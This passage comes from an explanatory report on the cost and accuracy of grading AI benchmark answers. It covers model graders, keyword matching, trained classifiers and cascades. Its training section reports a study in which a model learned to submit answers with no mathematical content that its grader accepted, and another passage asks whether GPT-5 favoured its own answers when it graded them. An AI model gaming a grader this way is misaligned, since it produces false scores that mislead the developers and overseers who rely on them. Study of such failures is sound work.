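Astra costs 80 times as much per token as Luna, but the total in the second row is more than 500 times the first because Astra also writes much more. If Astra wrote only a ten-token verdict for each answer, the total would be $4,080. Reasoning makes up most of Astra's cost, so the assumed output length affects the total more than any other token count. If Astra wrote 3,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, the total would be about $76,000.

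Reasoning may add little when the grader has a reference answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested Qwen and Gemma models as graders with and without a reasoning step, and found that it did not improve accuracy. Accuracy also improved little as models grew beyond about 10 billion parameters. However, the labels they treated as correct came from a model that gave its verdicts without reasoning, which could hide some of the benefit of reasoning.

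Grading twelve criteria separately is expensive because the program sends the same response twelve times. Putting all twelve criteria in a single call cuts the Astra bill by about two thirds, and in RAND's tests GPT-4.1 graded at least as well with the whole rubric in one call. Separate calls can instead use prompt caching, a discount for text the provider has recently processed. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for Astra and $0.40 to read it again, which would bring the $115,200 down to about $44,700. To get this saving, the program has to put the shared text first in the prompt and finish the first call before sending the other eleven.

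Model grading also costs less when the results can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, and this discount combines with the one for caching. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. A benchmark can save more by sending the model only the answers that keyword matching cannot settle, or only a sample.

Prices for small models have fallen quickly. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted OpenAI's launch prices for GPT-5.6 Luna as $1 and $6 per million tokens. They fell to $0.20 and $1.20 on 30 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. The first row of the table would have cost $516 at launch and $103 after the cut. The cost fell to $51 with a new model, GPT-6 Luna, so a benchmark's maintainers would have to change its grader to get the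 lower price.

### Grading compared with answering

Generating the answers also costs money, whatever the grading method. Chandak and colleagues compared the cost of answering with the cost of grading for 17 models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. On average, reference-based grading added only a small amount to the cost of answering.

The total was also no higher than for a multiple-choice test of the same models, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, and with the smaller Llama-4-Scout it could be lower. This is surprising, since a multiple-choice test needs no model grader. The explanation is that all 17 models wrote longer responses when they saw the options. They usually solved the problem first, and if their answer was not among the options, they tried again or checked the options one by one. In one example, Gemma-3 27B calculated an entropy change of 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose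 3.2 J/K as the closest. (The reference answer was zero.)

The saving over multiple choice doesn't help someone choosing between a keyword matcher and a model grader, because both would grade the same free-form answers and the matcher would still be cheaper. The important result for that choice is that the grader adds so little cost, partly because it had little text to process. Chandak and colleagues let reasoning models think for up to 16,384 tokens, but told them to put the final answer between two tags and graded only that part.

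The budget above gives a similar result. If the tested models all cost as much as Astra and write 1,500 tokens per question, of which the grader sees the last 350, generating the answers costs about $36,700. Grading them with Luna adds 0.14%, while grading with Astra, including its 1,000 tokens of reasoning, adds 76%. So even when the tested models are expensive, grading adds little to the cost only if the grader is cheap or writes little. If the tested models wrote 10,000 tokens per question, grading with Astra would add about 12%.

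Human grading is far more expensive than any of these. Chandak and colleagues' annotators took about a minute per MMLU-Pro response, and at that speed 600,000 answers would take 10,000 hours to grade.

### When grading costs more than answering

The result from the 17 models is an average in dollars, so it depends mostly on the most expensive models. When the tested model is cheap, grading can cost more than generating the answers. If all 20 models in the example cost as little as Luna, generating the answers would cost about $460. Grading them with Luna would add 11%, but grading them with Astra with reasoning would cost 61 times as much as generating them. So researchers who test many small open models are right to worry about the price of a leading grader.

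Agent benchmarks often require the grader to read a transcript of everything the agent did. Reading a 100,000-token transcript once with Astra would cost $0.80, so reading 600,000 of them would cost $480,000. Running the agent would probably still cost more. At the same prices, a run would cost about $4 if the agent built up the transcript evenly over 50 steps, wrote half of it and reread the earlier part from the cache at every step. But grading twelve criteria in separate calls without caching would cost $9.60 in input alone, more than twice as much as the run. Caching would reduce that to about $1.50.

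Grading can also be expensive when a developer uses the scores to train a model. A run of 2,000 steps with 1,024 answers per step needs about two million grades. Based on the first two rows of the table, these would cost $174 with Luna and $95,000 with Astra. The developer can't accept the delay that comes with a batch discount, because each step needs the scores from the one before. A cheap grader is also riskier in training, which rewards any answer that fools it. Chandak and colleagues warn that graders used this way may need to be stronger.

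Some benchmarks use a panel of graders. Three graders at the same price cost three times as much as one, and whether they make the score more accurate depends on how much they differ from one another.

### Small graders with an answer key

A stronger grader may be unnecessary if the prompt contains a good scoring standard. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. A leading model first extracted each question and its official scoring guidance from the published exam papers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 then answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each of these six configurations graded all six sets of answers, a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers three times, producing 3,456 grades.

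Raising Luna's effort from low to high improved its own answers from 79.0% to 93.4% of full marks, but changed the average score it gave as a grader by only 0.1 points. Its grading was less consistent at low effort, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points when it regraded the same answer, compared with 3.8 at high effort.

Lin also used two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as graders. The scores they gave differed from the cheap graders' average by no more than the cheap graders' own scores did. At 30 July prices, Sol cost 25 times as much per token as Luna.

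Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores. Differences in average strictness among the six cheaper graders explained only 0.2%. Another 4.3% came from differences in how the graders scored particular answers, which can also affect a ranking. The share explained by answers is high partly because some questions were harder than others, which affects every grader's scores, and because a quarter of the questions had only two possible marks.

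Replacing the two most expensive of the six graders with the two cheapest changed an answer's score by 1.9 points on average and 16.7 points at most. Including the leading models, average scores ranged from 84.5% with one grader to 88.9% with another, so a leaderboard should still use the same grader for every model.

The paper's title credits the rubric, but Lin uses that word for the whole scoring standard, including the official answer. For twelve of the questions, Lin removed parts of the standard and graded the answers again. The table gives the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

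| What the graders received | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to agreement. Removing the official answer as well greatly reduced agreement, raised the average score by 7.4 points, and made a grader's reasoning effort matter. Questions that a grader could solve alone, such as one in mathematics, were affected least. This fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference answer beat a far larger model without it.

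Lin had no human markers, so the study shows that cheap and expensive graders agree, but not whether either is right. The blank sheet always received zero and the official answers averaged 99%, which rules out gross errors but not a shared tendency to accept subtly wrong answers. On the essays, all the graders gave the six sets of answers nearly the same marks, perhaps because the essays were equally good or because the graders couldn't tell them apart.

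Panels of graders helped little. Average agreement was 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for all six. The worst pair reached 0.869, so a second grader mainly protects against a poor first choice. This supports spending money on the answer key before more or better graders.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained for grading can be much smaller than a chatbot because it doesn't have to generate text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' BERT-as-a-Judge has 210 million parameters. It computes the probability that a response is correct from the question, the response and the reference answer. This takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on the processor of an Apple M1 laptop, so one laptop could grade 600,000 answers in about 33 hours.

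Training the classifier on about a million responses labelled by a larger model took about 20 hours of graphics-card time. A version trained on 100,000 responses took two hours and was about as good on multiple choice and mathematics. The table compares the full version with regex matching and with the best of the larger untrained graders, which have 12 and 14 billion parameters. "Seen" means the classifier's training included questions from the same test.

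| Test | Regex | Classifier | Best larger grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (seen) | 88.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| SQuAD-v2 (seen) | 72.3 | 89.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH (seen) | 73.3 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| GPQA (not seen) | 68.0 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| DROP (not seen) | 77.0 | 88.2 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2025 (not seen) | 91.6 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

The classifier beats regex matching in every row. Its lead over the larger graders on SQuAD-v2 is less convincing, because the same model produced both its training labels and the labels used to score the graders, and the classifier falls slightly behind the larger graders on all three unseen tests. The AIME figures look better than they are, because the tested models solved so few problems that a grader could score well by rejecting every answer, as four others with scores of 85.3% probably did.

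Training matters more than size at this scale. Qwen-3 0.6B, which is almost three times as large as the classifier, matched only 50.2% of the MMLU labels before training and 94.3% after it. The classifier usually lost less than a point of accuracy on answers from models it had not trained on.

At Luna's price, running the classifier saves only about $50 on the whole benchmark. The better reasons to use it are that anybody can keep a copy, it gives the same answer the same score every time, and the answers never leave the laptop. It has been properly tested only on English questions with short, checkable answers, so it can't replace a rubric grader for long explanations.

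EvoGrader is an older classifier that grades students' explanations of evolutionary change by predicting whether each of nine ideas, such as heritability or competition, is present. It uses only which words appear in the answer, not their order, so it resembles a keyword matcher that has learned its keywords from human scores. *Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o on 1,000 answers that experts had scored. Out of 9,000 scores each, EvoGrader got 160 wrong (1.8%) and GPT-4o got 703 wrong (7.8%).

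The comparison gives EvoGrader an advantage because its developers built it using 10,270 human-scored answers, while GPT-4o received a basic prompt with no graded examples. The paper does not report whether the 1,000 test answers were separate from those 10,270, and any overlap would inflate EvoGrader's measured accuracy. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. Still, the researchers spent months on prompts without matching EvoGrader on any of the nine ideas, which is good evidence that a specialised classifier can beat a general model on a narrow task.

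Few benchmarks could use this approach. EvoGrader works because thousands of students have answered the same kind of question, whereas a benchmark may have 10,000 different questions and no scored answers to any of them. A grader that ignores word order also can't detect swapped roles or reversed cause and effect. This may matter little when grading students, who have no reason to write such sentences, but much more when grading a language model trained to score well.

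### Costs outside the grading call

Staff time can easily cost more than the calls. The table uses assumed times and a wage of $60 an hour for the example of 10,000 questions and 20 models.

| Task | Assumed time | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List synonyms for a keyword matcher | 3 minutes per question | 500 | $30,000 |
| Write twelve-item rubrics | 15 minutes per question | 2,500 | $150,000 |
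| Have an expert grade 100 answers from each model | 2 minutes per answer | 67 | $4,000 |

On these assumptions, keyword matching costs more than Luna, because writing the synonyms by hand costs $30,000 and Luna's calls cost $51. Matching is cheaper when a database already supplies the synonyms, as is the case for genes and drugs. Both methods also need reference answers, which the table leaves out.

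The rubrics cost more than the most expensive grader in the budget. If Lin's results hold more widely, authors can skip detailed criteria when a question has a good official answer, but many research questions don't have one. A leading model could draft 10,000 rubrics for about $1,000, assuming 3,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per rubric, but experts would still have to check them for errors like the unsupported citations in OpenBioRQ's model-written answers.

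A benchmark needs expert verdicts whichever grader it uses, and 100 answers per model is a small sample. If 70 of the 100 are correct and the grader accepts 90% of those, the margin of error on the 90% is about seven percentage points either way. A sample of this size is enough to detect a badly biased grader but not to rank models whose scores are close.

Changing the grader later costs little if the authors have kept the answers and the expert verdicts, because they then pay only for new calls, which cost $51 with Luna. A grader trained on a provider's service is harder to replace. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users and will withdraw existing fine-tuned models along with their base models, so it is safer to train an open-weight model as the grader.

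Model grading is also slower than keyword matching. A keyword matcher can process 600,000 short answers in minutes. In the study of evolutionary explanations, GPT-4o took 9 to 14 minutes to score 1,000 answers for one idea. At that rate, 600,000 calls would take about four to six days. Sending many calls at once shortens this, up to the provider's rate limit. The delay matters little for a benchmark that updates its leaderboard once a month, but a developer who tests a new version of a model every hour may prefer a matcher or a local classifier, even if a better grader costs only a few dollars.

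## Matching first and a model for the rest

A benchmark can use both matching and a model grader on the same answers. In the most common arrangement, called a cascade, a program compares each answer with the reference, marks the matches correct, and sends only the remaining answers to a model, whose verdict is final. This suits a strict matcher, which seldom accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. The model recovers most of the rejected right answers, and grading takes fewer model calls than if the model graded every answer.

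### Recall, false positives and cost

Suppose the matcher accepts a share *r*₁ of right answers and a share *f*₁ of wrong ones. Among the answers that fail to match, the model accepts a share *r*₂ of the right ones and *f*₂ of the wrong ones. A right answer gets credit if it matches, which has probability *r*₁, or if it fails to match and the model accepts it, which has probability (1 − *r*₁)*r*₂. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers, so the whole cascade has

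recall *r* = *r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*r*₂

false-positive rate *f* = *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂

If matching costs *c*₁ per answer and a model call costs *c*₂, the average cost per answer is

*c*₁ + (1 − *q*)*c*₂

where *q* is the share of all answers that match. For a tested model with true accuracy *p*, *q* = *p*·*r*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*f*₁.

If 600 of 1,000 answers are right (*p* = 0.6), and matching accepts 86% of the right answers (*r*₁ = 0.86) and 1% of the wrong ones (*f*₁ = 0.01), it accepts 516 right answers and 4 wrong ones. That makes *q* = 0.52, so the other 480 answers (48%) go to the model. Only 84 of them are right. If the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, the cascade's recall is 0.972 and its false-positive rate is about 0.06. The measured score is 0.607, compared with 0.520 from matching alone.

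For the 600,000 answers budgeted earlier, this cascade would cut the cost of grading with GPT-6.2 Astra, including its reasoning, from $27,840 to about $13,400. With GPT-6 Luna, the cost would fall from $51 to about $24, which hardly justifies the extra code. The saving also depends on how often the tested models are right. If a model is right only 10% of the time, more than 90% of its answers fail to match and still go to the grading model, so a cascade saves least on the hardest benchmarks.

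A cascade can also correct a reversed ranking. If *r*₂ is the same for two tested models, the gap between their recalls shrinks to 1 − *r*₂ times its former size. In the earlier example, the matcher accepted 78% of model A's right answers and 95% of model B's, which put the weaker model B ahead. Adding the same model grader as above raises the recalls to 0.956 and 0.990 and brings the scores to 0.687 and 0.618. Model A now leads by seven points, compared with a true gap of ten.

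Researchers have to measure *r*₂ and *f*₂ on the answers that fail to match, because these are harder to grade than the rest. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on answers to DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The model accepted 93% of all the right answers, but only 60% of the right answers that Math-Verify, Hugging Face's symbolic checker, had rejected. Math-Verify's recall was 0.935, so the formula gives 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.60 = 0.974, which is the recall they measured for the cascade. Using 93% for *r*₂ would give 0.995, which would mean the cascade misses one right answer in 200 instead of about one in 40.

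The same data show that a cascade can do better than its model does alone. A smaller DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accepted only 77% of the right answers when it graded everything. Huang and colleagues think small models overthink some easy cases. When Math-Verify settled those cases first, recall rose to 97%.

### False positives that the model never sees

In both formulas, the model can only add to what the matcher accepts. It can raise recall but can't lower the false-positive rate, because the wrong answers that matched never reach it. This does little harm when *f*₁ is 0.01. Loose keyword containment, which accepts any answer containing the expected terms, might have an *f*₁ of 0.20 on explanatory questions. The table repeats the example with only that figure changed.

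| Per 1,000 answers, 600 of them right | Strict matcher, *f*₁ = 0.01 | Loose keywords, *f*₁ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that match | 516 | 516 |
| Wrong answers that match | 4 | 80 |
| Answers sent to the model | 480 | 404 |
| Right answers the model accepts | 67 | 67 |
| Wrong answers the model accepts | 20 | 16 |
| Final recall | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Final false-positive rate | 0.06 | 0.24 |
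| Measured score | 0.607 | 0.679 |

With loose keywords, the cascade overstates the tested model's accuracy by eight points. A perfect model grader would not help, since accepting all 84 remaining right answers and none of the wrong ones would give a score of 0.680. The earlier false claim that aspirin increases clotting contains all the keywords, so a cascade would accept it without calling the model, although most model graders would probably detect the reversed direction.

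Loose matching sends fewer answers to the model, but this saves little money when calls are cheap. A very strict matcher that accepted only 40% of right answers and no wrong ones would send 760 of 1,000 answers to the model, compared with 404 for loose keywords. On 600,000 answers, the extra calls to Luna would cost about $18. For questions that need an explanation, it makes sense to let the matcher accept only answers identical to the reference, or to skip matching.

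The opposite arrangement reduces false positives. The program rejects answers that don't match, including correct ones in unexpected wording, and the model checks only the rest. Both must accept an answer, so the rates multiply, giving *r* = *r*₁*r*₂ and *f* = *f*₁*f*₂, where *r*₂ and *f*₂ are now measured on the matched answers. The cost is *c*₁ + *q*·*c*₂. With loose keywords, and a model that accepts 95% of the right answers it checks and 10% of the wrong ones, *f* falls from 0.20 to 0.02. Recall also falls, from 0.86 to 0.82, and the measured score is 0.498 when the true accuracy is 0.600.

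This order is better when a false acceptance does more damage than a false rejection, as in data collection. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to choose images for a visual question answering benchmark. A program kept captions containing words such as "at" or "during", which suggest a particular scene, and a model then checked that the image really showed an identifiable subject in that scene. The program must have thrown away many good images, but the researchers still had about a million valid samples and needed only 30,000. A benchmark that grades answers can't discard right answers this way, because each one it rejects lowers some model's score.

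### BioMedArena's scoring router

BioMedArena is an open-source toolkit that runs AI agents on 166 biomedical benchmarks. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BioMedArena*, describe a "scoring router" that picks a grading method according to the type of task:

1. For open-ended and multiple-choice tasks, a model grader gives the verdict. A matching program also runs, but the toolkit only records its result.
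2. For structured tasks, where the answer is an exact string, a number or a fixed pattern, the program first tries to extract an answer in the required format. If it succeeds, a matching rule compares that answer with the reference.
3. If the extraction fails, or the rule marks the answer incorrect, the toolkit sends any response that isn't empty to the model grader.

Only the structured tasks use a cascade, in which the extra step handles failures of both extraction and comparison. Wu and colleagues give two examples of answers this step should accept: "0.545" where the reference is "0.55", and "1/3" where it is "1:3".

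The model can also misgrade answers like these. Whether 0.545 is close enough to 0.55 depends on the precision the question asked for. A ratio of 1:3 is not always the same as a fraction of 1/3. If one plant has white flowers for every three with purple flowers, the ratio is 1:3, but a quarter of the plants are white. A grader told to forgive formatting differences could therefore accept a wrong answer to a genetics question. Because the router sends every rejected answer to the model and never reviews an accepted one, a lenient model can only raise scores.

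Wu and colleagues did not compare the router's verdicts with experts' verdicts, so its error rates are unknown. It's also unclear which grader produced some of their results. They describe the model as the main grader for multiple-choice questions, but their table of eight headline benchmarks lists several multiple-choice sets as scored by rule.

All their experiments use the same model grader, which they say "prevents scorer-induced variance". This prevents differences caused by changing graders, but one grader can still have different error rates for different tested models. Comparisons inside the toolkit, such as the same model with and without tools, at least share a grader. The headline 15-point lead over earlier published results is less reliable, because other teams may have used stricter or more lenient graders.

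### An exact-match filter before three models

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, VC-VQA, uses a much stricter matcher. Its 30,000 questions are about images, and the reference answers average 2.9 words. If a model's answer is identical to the reference, the program marks it correct. Otherwise, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B each judge whether it means the same thing, and the majority decides.

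A wrong answer can pass this filter only if the reference is wrong too. That should be rare here, since experts who worked out 900 answers independently agreed with the references 98.7% of the time. The filter is useful even with cheap graders, because each failed match requires three calls. The researchers tested 21 models and averaged three runs, so the simplest setting alone produced about 1.9 million answers, which would need 5.7 million calls without a filter. For every 10% of answers that match, the filter saves about 570,000 calls.

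Ma and colleagues write that the filter "substantially reduces" the number of calls, but they give no figure. The reduction could be small for some models, since the answer "The Eiffel Tower." does not exactly match "Eiffel Tower" unless the program normalises both.

The final verdicts look accurate. The three graders were unanimous on 97% of the samples, and when experts checked 900 randomly chosen predictions, they agreed with the majority on 99%. If those 900 included exact matches, the 99% slightly overstates the models' accuracy. For example, if half of them matched exactly and the experts accepted all of those, the nine or so disagreements would fall among the other 450, and the models' error rate on the answers they judged would be 2%. That's still very good, and short answers with a reference are the easiest case for a model grader.

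### Rule-based checkers in mathematics and general science

Huang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of a cascade. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected 8,000 responses from four models, and had GPT-4o label each response by comparing it with the reference. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some on general science, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.93. The table gives the recall of three rule-based checkers on answers from the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Skywork-OR1 is the hardest of the mathematics sets for the checkers, and WebInstruct-Verified covers general science, including physics and finance.

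| Checker | Average of four mathematics sets | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The checkers' precision in mathematics was above 99%, apart from one figure of 98.8%, so an answer that passes is almost certainly right. The paper's main recall figure, 86%, matches the average for Verl, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can parse mathematical notation and have considerably higher recall, but even they rejected simple equivalents, such as 45° for π/4.

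Recall also fell as the tested models improved. Math-Verify accepted 92% of correct answers from the two models that reason at length, and more from the two weaker ones. Stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which can be written in more ways. A leaderboard that relies on matching alone would therefore understate the lead of its best models.

Math-Verify's recall on general science was only 47%. With *p* = 0.6 and *f*₁ = 0.01, about 71% of the answers would go to the model, compared with 48% in the first example. A cascade on such questions saves less money, and its accuracy depends mostly on the model grader.

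Adding a model after Math-Verify raised recall by about three points in mathematics. Huang and colleagues say precision stayed above 98%, but their detailed results show this mainly for the three easier sets. On Skywork-OR1, precision ranged from 95% to 99%, depending on the model grader. The best grader, a small model that another team had trained to check answers, raised recall on that set from 88% to 98%, with 98% precision.

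The figures for *r*₂ are rough because so few right answers failed to match. If the four models contributed equally, each data set has about 500 answers from the DeepSeek model, and perhaps 25 of those in DeepscaleR were right answers that Math-Verify rejected. The study's random baseline, which accepts each answer with a probability of one half, accepted only 30% of these right answers. An error of that size is to be expected from so small a sample.

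In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested harder comparisons, using a benchmark that asks for equations, matrices and other complex expressions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about an answer, and human reviewers judged o3 correct in 94% of them. This supports using the model's grade as the final decision, although the sample excludes cases in which both graders made the same mistake. Aggarwal and colleagues chose o3 to grade their benchmark.

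### Gains and exploitation in training

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that the grader accepts. Grading errors therefore penalise good solutions (false negatives) or reward bad ones (false positives).

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different graders. "Matching alone" uses Math-Verify, which is also the first step in both cascades. The sound grader is the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the first row and a small checker trained by another team in the other rows. The exploited grader is a version of the DeepSeek model that Huang and colleagues trained to check answers. Scores are percentages.

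| Training set | Test | Before training | Matching alone | Cascade, sound grader | Cascade, exploited grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | Six mathematics tests | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics tests | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepscaleR, the cascade's advantage over matching was 2.3 points, and training took 25.7% longer. The advantage was largest on general science, where matching rejects correct answers most often. None of these differences is large, and 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond is only about seven of 198 questions. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run. The agreement across three training sets is better evidence than any single result.

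The last column shows what happened when the model in training learned to exploit its grader. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, this grader did better than the untrained one by the usual measures, with average recall of 62%, up from 49%, and precision of 73%, up from 68%. But after about 450 training steps on DeepscaleR, the model had learned to submit answers that had no mathematical content but that the grader accepted. The reward from the grader rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply, and the training run collapsed. On general science, the model ended up slightly worse than before training.

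The matcher did not protect against this, because a meaningless answer never matches the reference and so always goes to the model grader, which can accept it on its own. In the opposite order, the same answer would fail immediately.

To see how common the weakness is, Huang and colleagues gave various graders 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. They report six kinds in detail. The exploited grader accepted up to 35% of the answers of a given kind. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a general mathematics model, accepted up to 62%, and a smaller version accepted up to 78%. Size helped but wasn't sufficient. The ordinary Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters accepted at most 1.3%, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted up to 38%.

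Two versions of xVerify, a grader that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted at most 1.1%. The researchers then trained a model with the larger version, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that writing out reasoning gives a grader more chances to be misled by a worthless answer. That's plausible, but xVerify was also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

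A successful training run does not show that a grader is hard to fool. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter grader accepted up to 25% of some kinds of worthless answer, yet the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger model would have. The best current graders are far more capable than any of these and may be harder to fool, but the models that developers now train are also better at finding weaknesses.

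A benchmark used only for testing is at less risk, because the tested models aren't trained on its grades. The risk returns if a developer trains a model with the same grader and then reports the model's score on the benchmark. Adding some worthless answers to the sample that experts check is an easy precaution, since the grader should reject all of them.

### Routing by confidence

A match-first cascade sends the model every answer the matcher rejects and none that it accepts. A program could instead send the answers it classifies with the least confidence, whether it accepts or rejects them. The model could then correct false positives as well as false negatives.

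In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) built such a system, called PAJAMA. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs, each of which scores a response by features such as its structure or its consistency of topic. Given two responses to a question, each program votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the scores are close. The system keeps the programs that do best on 500 labelled examples and combines their votes, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. It measures uncertainty by how much the programs disagree and by how close the combined probability is to 50%. Pairs that are too uncertain go to a language model.

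On five sets of human or model preferences, the programs alone picked the preferred response 78% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5. When they passed uncertain pairs to OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, the combination was five points more accurate than OLMo alone and 2.9 times as fast. With most small models, accuracy peaked when the programs sent the model between 32% and 42% of the pairs. Sending more lowered accuracy, because the programs were more accurate than the model on the less uncertain pairs.

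Both measures of uncertainty worked better than choosing pairs at random or by length, but worse than an ideal router that passed on only the pairs the programs got wrong. The programs had 500 labelled examples to learn from, which probably explains part of their advantage over an off-the-shelf model.

PAJAMA predicts which of two responses people prefer, which is a different task from checking an answer against a reference. Programs that measure structure and topic would be no better than keywords at detecting that an answer had swapped aspirin and COX-1, and they could all assign high confidence to the wrong verdict. A benchmark could still route answers by confidence if its cheap grader is a classifier trained to judge correctness, because such a classifier produces a probability for every answer.

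### Why shared errors limit a cascade

In a cascade, the matcher grades the answers it can score with confidence and passes the rest to a model, so the cascade's results can differ from the model's only on the answers the matcher grades. The cascade's gain in accuracy over the model alone is the share of all answers that the matcher grades correctly and the model would get wrong, minus the share that the matcher grades incorrectly and the model would get right. Suppose the matcher grades 60% of the answers. If only the matcher is right on 3% of those and only the model is right on 2%, the cascade gains 0.6 points. Answers that both get wrong don't affect the difference, so if the two make mostly the same mistakes, combining them can't improve accuracy much.

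Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often this happens. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A decision model is a classifier that reads a rubric and an answer and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text. All five models graded 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human judgments.

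The decision models were good replacements for the language models. Each was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. On RiceChem, a set of students' chemistry answers, Jev agreed with the human marks 81% of the time, and the language models did 76% to 79% of the time.

However, the two kinds of grader made very similar errors. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Confidence was still useful, since both decision models' errors tended to occur when their confidence was low. But the high-confidence errors remain in the cascade's results, and a language model would seldom have corrected them.

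As a result, a cascade that began with Jev was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single grader, and one that began with the Decider at most 1.7. These figures overstate the gains, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence thresholds using the human verdicts. Using each company's more expensive model as the fallback didn't help, and the largest gain was then 1.7 points. The Decider's cascades also had little room to improve, because the Decider was already the best single grader on six of the nine sets of judgments.

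Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because the human raters may have been following a more generous convention that the rubric never stated. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower average scores than the raters did. An unstated convention would explain why the graders agreed with one another more than with people, and clearer rubrics might fix the mismatch more cheaply than a second grader would.

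A matcher and a model share fewer errors than two models do. A matcher rejects "45°" when the reference answer is "π/4", but a model can easily convert between them. This is why adding even a small model to Math-Verify recovers much of the lost recall. The main errors they share come from mistakes in the answer key, because both grade against it.

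## Benchmarks that score one part by matching and another by a model

A cascade uses matching and a model to reach one verdict on each answer. Other benchmarks keep a matched tier and a model-graded tier separate. Some give each grader different questions, some score every answer both ways, and some combine the two scores in a weighted sum at the end. The benefit of the cheaper matched tier depends heavily on which of these designs a benchmark uses.

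### Different questions for each grader

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's science benchmark of the same name, which has two tracks. The public set has 100 Olympiad questions, written by former medalists and coaches of international science olympiads, and 60 Research questions, written by scientists who have PhDs or are working towards them. Each Olympiad answer must be a single number or expression or, in biology, a phrase that a program could match approximately. Each Research question has a ten-point rubric, and an answer passes if it earns seven points.

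OpenAI has two tracks because short answers are easier to verify but limit the kinds of questions a benchmark can include. The Olympiad track has less biology than physics or chemistry because it is harder to write biology questions that end in a number or an expression.

Although OpenAI designed the Olympiad answers for matching, GPT-5 graded both tracks. On the Olympiad track, it received the reference answer and decided whether the response was equivalent. On the Research track, it received the rubric and returned a total. The published examples suggest why a matcher would struggle. The answer to one biology question is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", which a model could also phrase as "how fast the polymerase copies the gene". The answer key for a chemistry question lists "furan-2-carbaldehyde", which is usually called furfural. A matcher that only tolerates small spelling differences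 would reject the common name, though a program could convert chemical names into structures and compare those.

OpenAI told question writers to keep human and model grades within half a point of each other overall, but the paper gives no agreement figures. Half a point can matter at the pass mark, since an answer that an expert gives 7.0 fails if the model gives it 6.5. GPT-5 also graded its own answers. It tied with the newer GPT-5.2 for first place on the Research track and beat GPT-5.1, which Wang and colleagues call surprising. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 favored its own answers. However, the question writers had discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, which would tend to lower the scores of OpenAI's models. Regrading the answers with another company's model would be an easy way to check for favoritism.

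*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a program for part of its grading. It asks models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. A program can grade the multiple-choice questions, and a numerical answer is correct if it falls within a range set by experts. Free-form answers need a comparison with expert-written criteria. The paper's main reason for using three formats is that they test different skills: picking the right outcome from plausible alternatives, explaining the expected result, and estimating the size of an effect.

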